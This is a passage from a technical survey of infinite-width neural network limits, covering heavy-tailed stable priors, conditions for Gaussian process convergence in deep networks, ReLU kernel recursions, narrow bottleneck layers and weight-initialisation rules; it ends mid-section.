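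In a finite network, the function jumps by twice the scaled output weight wherever a unit switches. As the network widens, all these jumps shrink to zero if the weights are normal, but the largest keep their size if the weights are stable, so the stable limit has paths that jump. Over a short interval, the function with Cauchy weights usually changes less than the one with normal weights, but it occasionally changes by a large amount. For example, suppose each unit switches over the interval with probability p = 0.01. With normal output weights of variance 1/n, the change has standard deviation 0.2 and a median size of 0.13, and its size exceeds 1 with a probability of about six in ten million. With Cauchy weights of scale 1/n, the median size is only 0.02, but the probability of exceeding 1 is 0.013.

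### Finite variance without a Gaussian limit

Der and Lee also found a network with finite variances, and independent weights, whose limit is not Gaussian. Let the output weight v_j be 2^(−j) or −2^(−j) with equal probability, and let the hidden units be step units with values 1 and −1. The output is

f_n(x) = v_1 h_1(x) + … + v_n h_n(x)

with no further scaling. At a fixed input, v_j h_j(x) is again 2^(−j) or −2^(−j) with equal probability, so its characteristic function is cos(t/2^j). Applying the identity sin t = 2 sin(t/2) cos(t/2) n times gives

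sin t = 2^n sin(t/2^n) cos(t/2) cos(t/4) … cos(t/2^n)

The product of the cosines, which is the characteristic function of f_n(x), therefore equals

sin t / (2^n sin(t/2^n))

As n grows, the denominator approaches t, so the ratio approaches (sin t)/t, the characteristic function of the uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1.

With three hidden units, the output takes the values −7/8, −5/8, −3/8, −1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, each with probability 1/8. Each additional unit splits every value in two and halves the spacing.

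The variance of the output approaches 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and the network has a well-defined kernel, (1/3) E[h(x)h(x')]. A Gaussian process with that kernel would lie outside the interval from −1 to 1 with probability 0.083 at any given input, but the network's output always stays inside it. The first hidden unit contributes three quarters of the limiting variance. All the units after the tenth can together change the output by less than 0.001, so widening the network does not make its output Gaussian.

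The Lindeberg condition excludes such cases. Let the v_j be independent with mean zero and finite variances, and let V_n be the sum of the first n variances. The condition is that for every ε > 0,

(1/V_n) Σ_j E[v_j² ; |v_j| ≥ ε√V_n] → 0

where the sum runs from 1 to n and the expectation counts v_j² only when |v_j| is at least ε√V_n. In words, the share of the total variance that comes from weights comparable in size to √V_n must vanish. In the example √V_n never exceeds 0.58. With ε = 1/2 the first weight always counts, and the share stays at 3/4 or above.

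In Der and Lee's Gaussian theorem, which assumes this condition and bounded hidden units, the network

f_n(x) = (1/√V_n) [v_1 h_1(x) + … + v_n h_n(x)]

converges to a Gaussian process with kernel E[h(x)h(x')]. The proof takes an arbitrary linear combination of the outputs at finitely many inputs. Each v_j then appears multiplied by a bounded random factor, which cannot make a negligible weight dominant, so the products satisfy the Lindeberg condition too.

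Weights with a common bound satisfy the condition if V_n grows without limit, because every term in the Lindeberg sum is exactly zero once ε√V_n exceeds the bound. For step units and weights with random signs, the rate at which the weights decay decides the matter:

| Size of weight j | V_n | First unit's share of the variance at n = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 0.0001 | Gaussian |
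| 1/√j | about ln n + 0.58 | 0.10 | Gaussian |
| 1/j | approaches 1.64 | 0.61 | not Gaussian |
| 2^(−j) | approaches 0.33 | 0.75 | uniform at each input |

In the second row, the limit is Gaussian, but one unit still contributes a tenth of the variance in a network of 10,000 units.

The condition is still needed when the weights are normal. If v_j is normal with variance 4^(−j), the output of a step-unit network is exactly normal at each input. But the change in output between two inputs is normal only conditional on which units switched, and its variance depends heavily on whether the first unit did, so the outputs at the two inputs are not jointly normal.

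### Heavy tails in deep networks

Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended the stable limit to any number of layers, with all hidden widths growing together. Their weights and biases are independent and stable with one index α throughout. Let λ_W and λ_b be the scales of the weights and biases, and divide the weighted sum in every layer after the first by n^(1/α). In the limit, the pre-activations of layer ℓ at an input x are independent stable variables whose scale λ_ℓ follows from the layer before:

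λ_1^α = λ_b^α + λ_W^α (|x_1|^α + |x_2|^α + …)

λ_ℓ^α = λ_b^α + λ_W^α E|σ(Z)|^α

where x_1, x_2, … are the coordinates of x, and Z is stable with index α and scale λ_(ℓ−1). For several inputs the recursion runs over measures on a sphere.

The units of a deep layer are dependent, but reordering them does not change their joint distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence with this property consists of independent draws from a distribution that is itself random. Favaro and colleagues show, layer by layer, that this random distribution converges to a fixed stable distribution as the width grows.

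Their proof includes α = 2, but it assumes that |σ(z)| grows more slowly than |z|, which excludes ReLU even for normal weights.

In *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) let each layer have its own index α_ℓ and its own weight distribution. The weights in a layer are drawn independently from one symmetric distribution, which has either power-law tails or finite variance (α_ℓ = 2). The biases are assumed to be stable with the index of their layer, since no limit theorem changes their distribution. The activation function is continuous and bounded.

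Under these assumptions, a layer has a Gaussian limit if its own incoming weights have finite variance, even if the weights in earlier layers do not. A tanh network with two hidden layers can have Cauchy weights into both of them and still converge to a Gaussian process if the output weights have finite variance and the output bias is normal. The Cauchy weights then affect only the kernel. If instead the output weights are Cauchy and all the others are normal, the limit is a stable process. Neal had already judged combining Gaussian and non-Gaussian priors the most interesting choice for networks with more than one hidden layer. The weights 2^(−j) do not contradict the theorem, because they are not drawn from a single distribution.

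Infinite variance does not always prevent a Gaussian limit. If a weight exceeds t in absolute value with probability t^(−2), for t ≥ 1, its variance is only just infinite. Jung and colleagues include this case under α = 2, with a divisor somewhat larger than √n (about 245 instead of 100 at n = 10,000).

Can the activation function be unbounded? The scale of each layer depends on E|σ(Z)|^α, and a stable variable Z of index α below 2 has no finite moment of order α. For ReLU the expectation is therefore infinite. Jung and colleagues work through an example with no biases, the input (1, 0, …, 0) and weights that exceed t in size with probability t^(−α). The contribution of one hidden unit to a unit in the next layer, before scaling, exceeds t with probability

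(1/2) t^(−α) (1 + α ln t)

The logarithm makes the tail slightly too heavy for the divisor n^(1/α), so the pre-activations grow without bound as n increases. For α = 1, the required divisor is 3.4 times n^(1/α) at n = 100, 6.0 times at n = 10,000 and 8.5 times at n = 1,000,000.

The order of the layers matters here too. For stable weights, Jung and colleagues allow the activation function to grow like |z|^β if β is below α_(ℓ−1)/α_ℓ for every layer ℓ after the first. Normal weights followed by Cauchy weights give a ratio of 2, which allows ReLU. Cauchy weights followed by normal weights give a ratio of 1/2, so the activation function must grow more slowly than the square root of |z|.

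### How rough the functions are

Favaro and colleagues proved convergence only on finite lists of inputs, which left open whether their networks converge as whole functions. Soto (2024), in *Wide Stable Neural Networks*, answered this for activation functions that grow more slowly than linearly. Soto assumes that all the parameters are stable with the same index α below 2, and that the activation function is Hölder continuous with exponent κ, so a small change of size r in its argument changes its value by at most a constant times r^κ. For tanh, κ is 1.

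Soto measures roughness by the integral of

|f(x) − f(y)|^p / |x − y|^(sp+d)

over all pairs of inputs in a bounded region, where d is the input dimension. The larger s is, the closer together the values at nearby inputs must be for the integral to be finite. Soto proves that it is finite for the limiting function when s is below κ and p is below α, provided that p also exceeds d/(d + s). Such a p exists only if α is above d/(d + κ). For tanh this means α above 1/2 with one input and above 0.91 with ten, so the Cauchy case is always included. The wide network converges to its limit in the corresponding space of functions. For a single hidden layer κ can be anything up to 1, and for deeper networks Soto needs κ = 1.

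Functions with jumps can have this kind of smoothness. On a line, a function with a single jump has a finite integral exactly when sp is below 1, which is true of every permitted pair if α ≤ 1. If α is above 1, Soto finds that the limit of a tanh network with one input is continuous. If α is below 1, the limit is continuous because the absolute values of the scaled output weights have a finite sum even in the limit, so the function is a uniformly convergent sum of tanh curves. Very steep rises in these functions can look like jumps in plots. Step units produce real jumps.

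Convergence in a function space also carries over to Bayesian inference. Soto proves that the posterior under a wide stable network approaches the posterior under its infinite-width limit when the data are noisy measurements of local averages of an unknown function. Reconstructing an image with sharp edges from blurred observations is one such problem.

### For and against heavy-tailed priors

The original argument for heavy tails was that they would let hidden units represent features of the data. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) still lists the negligible contribution of each unit among the limitations of independent Gaussian weights. As a second argument, *α-Stable convergence of heavy-/light-tailed infinitely wide neural networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites heavy-tailed weights in trained ResNet and VGG image classifiers, and proofs that stochastic gradient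 descent can produce such weights. This evidence supports a heavy-tailed prior indirectly at best, because training also makes the weights depend on each other, and a prior describes the weights before any data arrive.

Heavy-tailed weights do not fix every problem with the Gaussian limit. If the weights are independent, a network's outputs are still independent of each other in the limit. Neal's solution is to introduce dependence among the weights leaving each hidden unit, so that the outputs can share that unit's feature. Favaro and colleagues also suspected that very deep stable networks would degenerate as Gaussian ones do, perhaps more slowly, but they did not test this.

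The main objection is computational, because the formulas for Gaussian process prediction need a covariance matrix and the limiting process has none. Neal said in 2022 that there was no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting process, and that actual networks might therefore be useful after all.

There is a way to bring the Gaussian formulas back. A symmetric stable variable with α below 2 is a normal variable with a random variance. A Cauchy variable, for instance, is normal with variance 1/Z², where Z is standard normal. Give each output weight v_j its own random variance S_j. Once we know these variances and the hidden units, the network is a Gaussian process with kernel

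n^(−2/α) [S_1 h_1(x) h_1(x') + … + S_n h_n(x) h_n(x')]

The S_j have such heavy tails that the law of large numbers fails, and the kernel remains random at infinite width. The limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes, and data can shift the posterior towards kernels in which particular hidden units dominate.

Giving every weight its own variance matters here. Der and Lee instead considered a Gaussian process multiplied by a single heavy-tailed random factor. The resulting values have infinite variance, but the factor cancels out of the predictive mean and changes only the uncertainty around it.

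Loría and Bhadra (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, credit the first computationally viable method to their own earlier paper, *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). That method handles one hidden layer of step units and samples the random variances by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It did well on functions with jumps when there were one or two inputs. But it has to enumerate the ways a step unit can divide the training examples, so the number of operations grows as m^(d+2) for m examples and d inputs. With 100 examples, that is on the order of a million operations for one input and 10^24 for ten. The 2024 paper avoids the enumeration in deep networks by letting all the weights in each layer after the first share one random variance, so those weights are no longer independent. Loría and Bhadra report that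 this predicts better than competing methods on benchmark data.

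## 2009 to 2018: from one hidden layer to many

Neal's theorem assumes independent hidden units, and at finite width only the units in the first hidden layer are independent. A formula for the kernel of a deep network existed by 2009, but the proof that deep networks approach the Gaussian process with that kernel came only in 2018.

### The kernel recursion

Write K_ℓ for the kernel of the pre-activations in layer ℓ. As before, the first layer with normal weights and biases is a Gaussian process with kernel

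K_1(x, x') = C_b + C_W (x · x')/n_0

Now suppose that the pre-activations of layer ℓ are independent Gaussian processes, one per unit, all with kernel K_ℓ. A unit in the next layer adds up contributions from many independent units, just as the output of Neal's network does. His formula therefore gives

K_(ℓ+1)(x, x') = C_b + C_W E[σ(u) σ(v)]

where u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, variances K_ℓ(x, x) and K_ℓ(x', x'), and covariance K_ℓ(x, x'). By the central limit theorem the next layer again consists of Gaussian processes. They have zero covariance with each other and so are independent, which means that the same step applies to the layer after. With L hidden layers, the kernel of the output is K_(L+1).

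For each pair of inputs x and x', the two variances and the covariance at one layer determine those at the next. In the first layer these depend only on the lengths of x and x' and on their dot product, so the same is true of the output's kernel at any depth. Rotating all the inputs together therefore leaves the kernel unchanged, as does shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, so the prior contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

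The expectation is a two-dimensional integral, and for some activation functions it has a closed form. Williams's arcsine formula for the error function, for example, works at every layer. In the earlier example with inputs 0 and 1, one hidden layer gave variances of 0.465 and 0.590 and a covariance of 0.345. Feeding these into the formula again, with C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, gives variances of 0.320 and 0.364 and a covariance of 0.219 for two hidden layers. The correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

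### The kernel for ReLU

Let u and v have standard deviations s and s' and correlation ρ, and let θ = arccos ρ, an angle between 0 and π. For ReLU,

E[σ(u) σ(v)] = (s s'/(2π)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

One way to derive this is to take s = s' = 1 and vary ρ. For jointly normal variables, the derivative of E[σ(u)σ(v)] with respect to ρ is E[σ'(u)σ'(v)]. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so E[σ'(u)σ'(v)] is the probability that u and v are both positive, which is (π − θ)/(2π). At ρ = −1, one of the two variables is always negative, so E[σ(u)σ(v)] is zero. Integrating from ρ = −1 gives the formula.

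If x = x', then θ = 0 and the expectation is s²/2. ReLU thus halves the mean square, and C_W = 2 with C_b = 0 exactly makes up for it, so the variance stays the same from layer to layer. The correlation then follows the rule

ρ_next = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

For two orthogonal inputs and for two opposite ones, it develops as follows:

| Pre-activations in layer | Correlation, orthogonal inputs | Correlation, opposite inputs |
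|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.605 | 0.494 |

The second row is the output of a network with one hidden layer. The outputs at the orthogonal inputs are already correlated, because ReLU never gives a negative number. The average product of two independent ReLU outputs is 1/(2π), about 0.159, and multiplying by C_W doubles it. With these variances, the rule raises any correlation below 1, so each extra layer makes the function's values at two inputs more alike.

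### A correct formula from a faulty argument

The ReLU recursion goes back to Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), who wanted kernels for support vector machines. These are classifiers that need only the kernel values between examples. Cho and Saul considered the activation functions that are zero for negative z and z^r for positive z. The exponent r = 0 gives a step and r = 1 gives ReLU. For normal weights without biases they found

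k_r(x, y) = (1/π) |x|^r |y|^r J_r(θ)

where θ is the angle between the inputs, J_0(θ) = π − θ, and J_1(θ) = sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ. They called these arc-cosine kernels.

Cho and Saul went from one layer to several by using the fact that any kernel is a dot product of feature vectors, k(x, y) = Φ(x) · Φ(y). For a wide layer, Φ(x) is the list of all the hidden units' outputs, suitably scaled. They reasoned that if Φ mimics one layer, then Φ(Φ(x)) should mimic two. Matthews and colleagues object that this expression has no meaning. Φ takes a vector with as many coordinates as x and returns a list that may be infinitely long, so it cannot take its own output as an input.

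The formula still applies to feature vectors because k_r depends on its inputs only through their lengths and the angle between them. Substituting the lengths of Φ(x) and Φ(y) and the angle between them gives exactly the kernel recursion with C_W = 2 and C_b = 0. In a random network, this substitution corresponds to applying normal weights to Φ(x) and Φ(y), which produces two jointly normal pre-activations with covariance Φ(x) · Φ(y), whatever the dimension of the feature vectors.

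Cho and Saul tested their kernels on two sets of small grey-scale images designed to favour deep networks. One task was to judge whether a rectangle was wider than it was high, and the other was to judge whether a white region was convex. Kernels with one to six layers had error rates of 22.36% to 25.64% on the rectangles and 17.15% to 20.51% on the convex regions. The best earlier error rates were 22.50% on the rectangles, from a deep belief network (an early kind of deep network), and 18.63% on the convex regions. The lowest error rate in each range is somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of 18 kernels on the test data.

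The multilayer kernels worked well only if every layer after the first used r = 1. Cho and Saul had no formal explanation, but suspected that the other exponents lose or distort the length of the input. For r = 0, k(x, x) is 1 for every input, so the length is lost. For r = 2, doubling the length of x multiplies k(x, x) by 16 after one layer and by 256 after two. Only r = 1 keeps k(x, x) equal to |x|² at every layer.

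Hazan and Jaakkola (2015), in *Steps Toward Deep Kernel Methods from Infinite Neural Networks*, derived a kernel for the second layer by making the first layer infinite from the start. An infinite layer has one hidden unit for every possible weight vector w. The weights from this layer to a unit in the next form a function u(w), which Hazan and Jaakkola drew from a Gaussian process with covariance C(w_1, w_2). The unit's pre-activation is the average of u(w) σ(w · x) over w. This average is normally distributed, so the kernel of the second layer is again an expectation E[σ(z_1)σ(z_2)] over two jointly normal variables.

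Matthews and colleagues credit Hazan and Jaakkola with the recursion, but the two constructions differ in the covariance of z_1 and z_2, which for Hazan and Jaakkola is

E[σ(w_1 · x) C(w_1, w_2) σ(w_2 · x')]

with w_1 and w_2 drawn independently. If C is an ordinary smooth function, hidden units with similar incoming weights also have similar outgoing weights. Such contributions do not cancel, which is why an average over the layer has a nonzero limit here, whereas independent weights require dividing the sum by √n. Independent weights correspond to the extreme case in which C is white noise. The double expectation then collapses to E[σ(w · x)σ(w · x')], as in the recursion. Hazan and Jaakkola worked out only two hidden layers, and remarked that the weights of a third would be functions of functions.

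### Why the recursion is not yet a proof

The recursion assumes that the pre-activations feeding a layer are Gaussian and independent. At finite width this is true only of the first layer. Consider a ReLU network with normal weights, C_W = 2, no biases, layers of width n, and an input at which the first pre-activations have variance 1. Once the first hidden layer is fixed, the pre-activations of the second are independent normal variables, but they all have the same variance

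S = (2/n) [σ(z_1)² + … + σ(z_n)²]

and S differs from one draw of the first layer to the next. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 5/n. At width 10 the standard deviation of S is 0.71, so in some networks the second-layer pre-activations are all large and in others all small. Each of them has a fourth moment of 3(1 + 5/n), which is 4.5 at width 10, against 3 for a standard normal variable.

Both defects disappear as n grows, but the next layer sums n terms, so the number of terms grows while each term approaches its limit. Matthews and colleagues warn that how fast the terms approach their limits could affect the distribution in later layers.

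An artificial example shows how. Let a layer have n units with independent outputs X_1, …, X_n, and let the layer below have width m. Suppose each X_j is √m or −√m with total probability 1/m and is otherwise standard normal. As m grows, each X_j becomes standard normal in the limit. Now look at the sum

(X_1 + … + X_n)/√n

If m goes to infinity first, the extreme values vanish and the sum is standard normal. If m = n, there is on average one extreme value among the n terms, and after the division it contributes 1 or −1. The limit is then a standard normal variable plus a random number of these contributions. It has variance 2 and is not normal, even though each term becomes normal as m goes to infinity.

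### Widening one layer at a time, or all together

The sequential limit avoids the difficulty. With two hidden layers, n_1 first goes to infinity while n_2 stays fixed. The second layer's pre-activations are then exactly Gaussian and independent, so Neal's argument applies to them when n_2 also goes to infinity. Jaehoon Lee and co-authors argued for the Gaussian limit this way in 2018, at the same conference where Matthews and colleagues presented a first version of their result.

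A sequential limit implies that a network approximates the Gaussian process to any desired accuracy when n_2 is large enough and n_1 is large enough for that n_2. The required n_1 may be enormously larger than n_2, so a network with two layers of 1,000 units each, or any other network with equal widths, need not meet this condition. Hanin calls the sequential limit somewhat unnatural and points out that it helps little in studying corrections at finite width.

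In the simultaneous limit all the hidden widths grow together. For the ReLU network described above, with widths n_1 and n_2 and an output of variance 1, the fourth moment of the output is exactly

3 (1 + 5/n_1)(1 + 5/n_2)

This tends to 3 regardless of the order or rates at which the widths grow, so the fourth moment shows no problem like the one in the artificial example. But one moment does not determine a distribution, so the general case needs a theorem.

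### The theorem of 2018

The first version by Matthews and colleagues required ReLU and particular growth rates for the widths. Their longer paper of the same year removes both restrictions. It assumes the following:

| Part of the network | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Depth, input and output dimension | Fixed |
| Weights | Independent, normal, mean 0, variance C_W divided by the width of the layer below |
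| Biases | Independent, normal, mean 0, variance C_b |
| Activation function | Continuous, with a linear envelope |
| Hidden widths | All strictly increasing along the sequence of networks |
| Inputs | A countable set |

The variances C_W and C_b may differ between layers. A linear envelope means that there are constants c and m with

|σ(z)| ≤ c + m|z| for every z

The constants c = 1 and m = 0 work for tanh, and c = 0 and m = 1 work for ReLU. Under these assumptions, the network's outputs converge in distribution to independent Gaussian processes with mean zero and the kernel given by the recursion. The theorem provides no error bound, so Matthews and colleagues measured the distance to the limit in experiments.

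The widths may grow at very different rates. For example, three layers may have 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 units, or they may all have the same number. The theorem requires the widths to strictly increase, but its conclusion also holds if they merely tend to infinity. In that case, every subsequence of the networks contains a further subsequence along which all the widths strictly increase, and the theorem gives the same limit each time. The whole sequence therefore converges to that limit.

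Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, allow activation functions with jumps, such as the step function, provided that σ is continuous at 0 or C_b is positive. A normal variable with positive variance has probability zero of landing exactly on a jump. Without biases the variance can be zero, and then the pre-activation is always 0, so a jump at 0 could matter.

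The linear envelope can also be relaxed. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence at finitely many inputs under the weaker bound |σ(z)| ≤ a + b|z|^m for some power m, which allows z² and z³. Removing the assumption that the weights are normal took a different proof, which Hanin supplied.

### The proof by exchangeability

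Matthews and colleagues begin by reducing the problem to single numbers. For a countable set of inputs it is enough to treat finite lists, and a random vector converges to a normal one if every linear combination of its entries converges to the corresponding normal variable. Leaving out the bias, any linear combination of a layer's pre-activations, over several units and inputs, has the form

(X_1 + … + X_n)/√n

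where X_j collects everything that passes through unit j of the layer below. For one unit and one input, X_j is simply √C_W ε_j σ(z_j), with ε_j standard normal.

The terms X_j are not independent, but they are exchangeable: reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Once the outputs of the layer two steps down are fixed, the X_j are independent and identically distributed. A central limit theorem that Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher proved in 1958 covers such sums. Matthews and colleagues adapt it to the following conditions, for terms with mean zero whose variance tends to v:

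1. E[X_1 X_2] = 0
2. E[X_1² X_2²] tends to v²
3. E|X_1|³ grows more slowly than √n

Because the weights are independent with mean zero, the first condition holds at once.

The second condition requires the squares of two terms to become uncorrelated in the limit, so that the layer has no shared random scale there. In the ReLU network, with X_1 and X_2 coming from the second hidden layer, E[X_1² X_2²] is 1 + 5/n and v is 1. The condition therefore holds as n grows, with an error of 0.5 at width 10 and 0.005 at width 1,000. If all the units shared a random factor that did not converge to a constant, the condition would fail and the limit would be a mixture of Gaussian processes.

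The third condition excludes rare, very large terms. In the artificial example with m = n, a term has size √n with probability 1/n, so E|X_1|³ is roughly √n, which is just too large. The example satisfies the other two conditions.

To verify the second and third conditions, Matthews and colleagues work upwards from the first layer, showing that the eighth moments of the pre-activations are bounded independently of the widths. The linear envelope then also bounds the eighth moments of the activation function's outputs, since the eighth moment of c + m|z| is finite whenever that of z is. For σ(z) = z², the same step would require the sixteenth moment of z, and the thirty-second moment one layer further down. These moments are all finite with normal weights, so a polynomial bound also suffices.

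The proof also uses bounded moments to show that the covariances at finite width converge to those in the recursion. Convergence in distribution alone does not guarantee that E[σ(u)σ(v)] converges. In the artificial example, each X_j converges in distribution to a standard normal variable, but its variance approaches 2 instead of 1. Bounded higher moments rule this out. If one layer converges, the conditions therefore hold at the next layer, and that layer converges too.

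Bracale and colleagues take a route that does without the central limit theorem. If the weights are normal, then a layer's pre-activations are exactly normal once the layer below is fixed, with a covariance matrix Σ_n that is an average over that layer. Their characteristic function at a vector t is therefore

E[exp(−½ tᵀ Σ_n t)]

If Σ_n converges to a fixed matrix, the expectation also converges, because the exponential never exceeds 1. The proof then requires only a law of large numbers for Σ_n. It is shorter than a proof by a central limit theorem but depends on the weights being normal, whereas a central limit theorem could in principle handle other distributions.

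### An activation function that breaks the result

Matthews and colleagues also describe a continuous activation function for which the conclusion fails. Let F be the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Apply F first, and then the inverse of the distribution function of the Cauchy distribution:

σ(z) = tan(π(F(z) − ½))

If z is standard normal, F(z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and σ(z) has a Cauchy distribution. This function looks harmless near zero but explodes further out:

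| z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(z) | 1.8 | 14 | 236 | 10,050 | 1.1 million |

For large z it grows like z exp(z²/2), far beyond any linear envelope, or any polynomial one.

When one hidden layer of such units has pre-activations of variance 1 and normal output weights of variance 1/n, the output grows like √n because E[σ(z)²] is infinite. This happens even though all moments of the weights are finite. Dividing the output by a further √n makes it converge to a Cauchy variable of scale 0.80. The stable limits produced by heavy-tailed weights can therefore also arise from normal weights and a sufficiently steep activation function.

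The Gaussian limit for one hidden layer holds where the variance of the pre-activations is small enough, here below 1/2, as with the activation exp(z²). With a linear envelope, the limit holds at every input and for every C_W and C_b.

### From countably many inputs to whole functions

A countable set of inputs may be infinite, and it may even include every point with rational coordinates. Since a continuous function is determined by its values at such points, one might expect convergence there to settle everything. It does not, because of how Matthews and colleagues measure the distance between two functions. They list the inputs as x_1, x_2, … and add up

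2^(−i) min(1, |f(x_i) − g(x_i)|)

over all i. The hundredth input can contribute at most 2^(−100), so the distance is small whenever the functions agree on the first few dozen inputs. Convergence in this sense amounts to convergence on finite lists, and a narrow spike at a random place still slips through. Matthews and colleagues say plainly that their theorem does not cover continuity, boundedness or differentiability.

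Bracale and colleagues close this gap for normal weights and Lipschitz activation functions, meaning those for which

|σ(z) − σ(z')| ≤ Λ|z − z'|

with some constant Λ. This includes tanh and ReLU, both with Λ = 1, but not z² or the step function. Tightness is the missing ingredient, and the proof obtains it by bounding how much the network f can change between two inputs x and y, in the following steps.

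The bias cancels in the difference f(x) − f(y), which is normally distributed given the values in the layer below. The variance of this difference is C_W times the average over j of [σ(z_j(x)) − σ(z_j(y))]². By the Lipschitz condition, this is at most C_W Λ² times the average of [z_j(x) − z_j(y)]².

For an even number p, the p-th moment of a normal variable is a constant c_p times its variance to the power p/2. That power of an average is at most the average of the p-th powers, so

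E|f(x) − f(y)|^p ≤ c_p (C_W Λ²)^(p/2) E|z_1(x) − z_1(y)|^p

Each layer contributes the same factor. In the first layer the expectation is a constant times |x − y|^p. Altogether,

E|f(x) − f(y)|^p ≤ H |x − y|^p

where H depends on p, the depth, C_W and Λ, but not on the width.

Under the Kolmogorov–Chentsov criterion, such a bound implies tightness if p is larger than the input dimension d. For images of 784 pixels, p = 786 is enough. This condition is easy to meet with normal weights because all their moments are finite. The moving spike does not satisfy the bound with d = 1 and p = 2. Its values at two inputs a distance 1/n apart differ by an amount of order 1 with a probability of order 1/n, so the left-hand side is of order 1/n, while the bound requires it to be at most of order 1/n².

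With tightness, the network converges as a random continuous function. Any quantity that depends continuously on the function, such as its maximum over a bounded region, then converges too. Bracale and colleagues prove joint convergence for all the units of a layer.

The bound also implies that the limiting functions are Hölder continuous with any exponent below 1 − d/p, and therefore with any exponent below 1, since p can be arbitrarily large. Bracale and colleagues left open whether the exponent can be 1, and whether a differentiable activation function gives a differentiable limit. For activation functions that are irregular only at zero, Holzmüller and Schölpple have since determined how many derivatives the limit has.

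### What happens if one layer stays narrow

In all these theorems, every hidden layer widens. But some networks have narrow layers on purpose. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses its input by passing it through a small layer. Agrawal and colleagues studied networks in which some hidden layers keep a fixed width while the others grow.

A narrow layer divides the network into two parts. The first maps the input to the H values of the narrow layer, and the second maps those values to the output. Each part has only wide hidden layers, so each approaches a Gaussian process. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the whole network approaches the composition of the two, in which the output of the first random function is the input to the second. Each additional narrow layer adds another function to the composition. Researchers had already proposed such compositions as models in their own right,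 under the name deep Gaussian processes.

The proof has to show that the second part converges uniformly over bounded regions of its inputs. Convergence on fixed lists of inputs is not enough, because the second part receives random inputs that change as the first part widens.

A composition of Gaussian processes is generally not a Gaussian process. Given the values g(x) in the narrow layer, the output is Gaussian with covariance K(g(x), g(x')), where K is the kernel of the part of the network after that layer. Since g is random, this covariance is random too, and the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes.

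ReLU networks without biases, with C_W = 2 and ReLU also in the narrow layer, make the departure easy to see. If all H narrow units have negative pre-activations, they pass on only zeros, and the output is exactly zero. At any nonzero input this has probability 2^(−H), however wide the other layers are. The fourth moment, for an output of variance 1, is 3(1 + 5/H):

| Width H of the narrow layer | Probability that the output is exactly 0 | Fourth moment |
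|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 3.15 |
| Infinite | 0 | 3 |

A narrow layer also keeps different outputs dependent, because their squares remain correlated, as they do with a single hidden layer of finite width. Agrawal and colleagues derive this correlation for general variances. In the ReLU example it is 5/(2H + 15), the same as for a network whose only hidden layer has H units. Without biases, adding wide layers after the narrow one does not reduce the correlation. Biases do reduce it, since each later layer then adds a constant to the output's variance in every draw, making the random part a smaller share of that variance.

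A narrow layer may suit some data better than a wide one. Agrawal and colleagues compared networks by their marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior assigns to the observed targets. On each of three small data sets, the marginal likelihood was highest at a finite width: 8 for measurements of iris flowers, 64 for house prices in Boston, and 1,024 for an artificial task with 120 points on two interlocked rings. The evidence is modest because they tuned the variances separately for each architecture on the same data and did not report errors on new examples. A width of 1,024 is also not narrow for 120 points.

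If the narrow layer widens after all the others, the limit is again the ordinary Gaussian process, which the recursion gives when the narrow layer counts as one more hidden layer. The second part depends on the narrow layer only through dot products of its outputs, divided by H. Because the first part is already infinitely wide, these are averages over independent units, and by the law of large numbers they converge to fixed values as H grows. Agrawal and colleagues prove this result for networks with a single narrow layer.

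## 2010 onward: choosing the variances so that signals survive depth

For any finite C_W and C_b, a wide network of fixed depth has a Gaussian limit, provided its activation function does not grow too fast. In a deep network, though, most choices of the two variances give a limit that is useless for learning. The random function may be nearly constant, take enormous values, or be so irregular that its values at nearby inputs are unrelated. People training networks ran into this problem in practice, and their first solutions were simple rules for the size of the weights.

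### Two rules for the size of the weights

In 2010 a common recipe was to set the biases to zero and draw each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the width of the layer below. The variance of such a weight is 1/(3n), so C_W = 1/3. Glorot and Bengio (2010) showed in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that when the activation function is close to linear, as tanh is near zero, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by C_W. With C_W = 1/3, five layers reduce the variance to 1/243 of its original value.

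Training also needs a signal in the other direction. Gradient descent uses the derivative of the error with respect to each pre-activation, and backpropagation computes these derivatives layer by layer, from the output down. The derivative at a unit is a weighted sum over the units above it. Let n_in be the width of the layer below a set of weights and n_out the width of the layer above. The forward signal then keeps its size if the weight variance is 1/n_in, and the backward signal if it is 1/n_out. Glorot and Bengio compromised on

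2/(n_in + n_out)

which is 0.00133 between layers of 1,000 and 500 units, where the two conditions require 0.001 and 0.002. If all layers have the same width, the rule amounts to C_W = 1. In tanh networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, it cut the test error from 27.15% to 15.60% on artificial images of geometric shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gain was only from 1.76% to 1.64%.

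ReLU is not close to linear near zero, so it needs a different constant, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Since ReLU halves the mean square, each layer without biases multiplies the variance by C_W/2. Starting from a variance of 1, twenty layers give:

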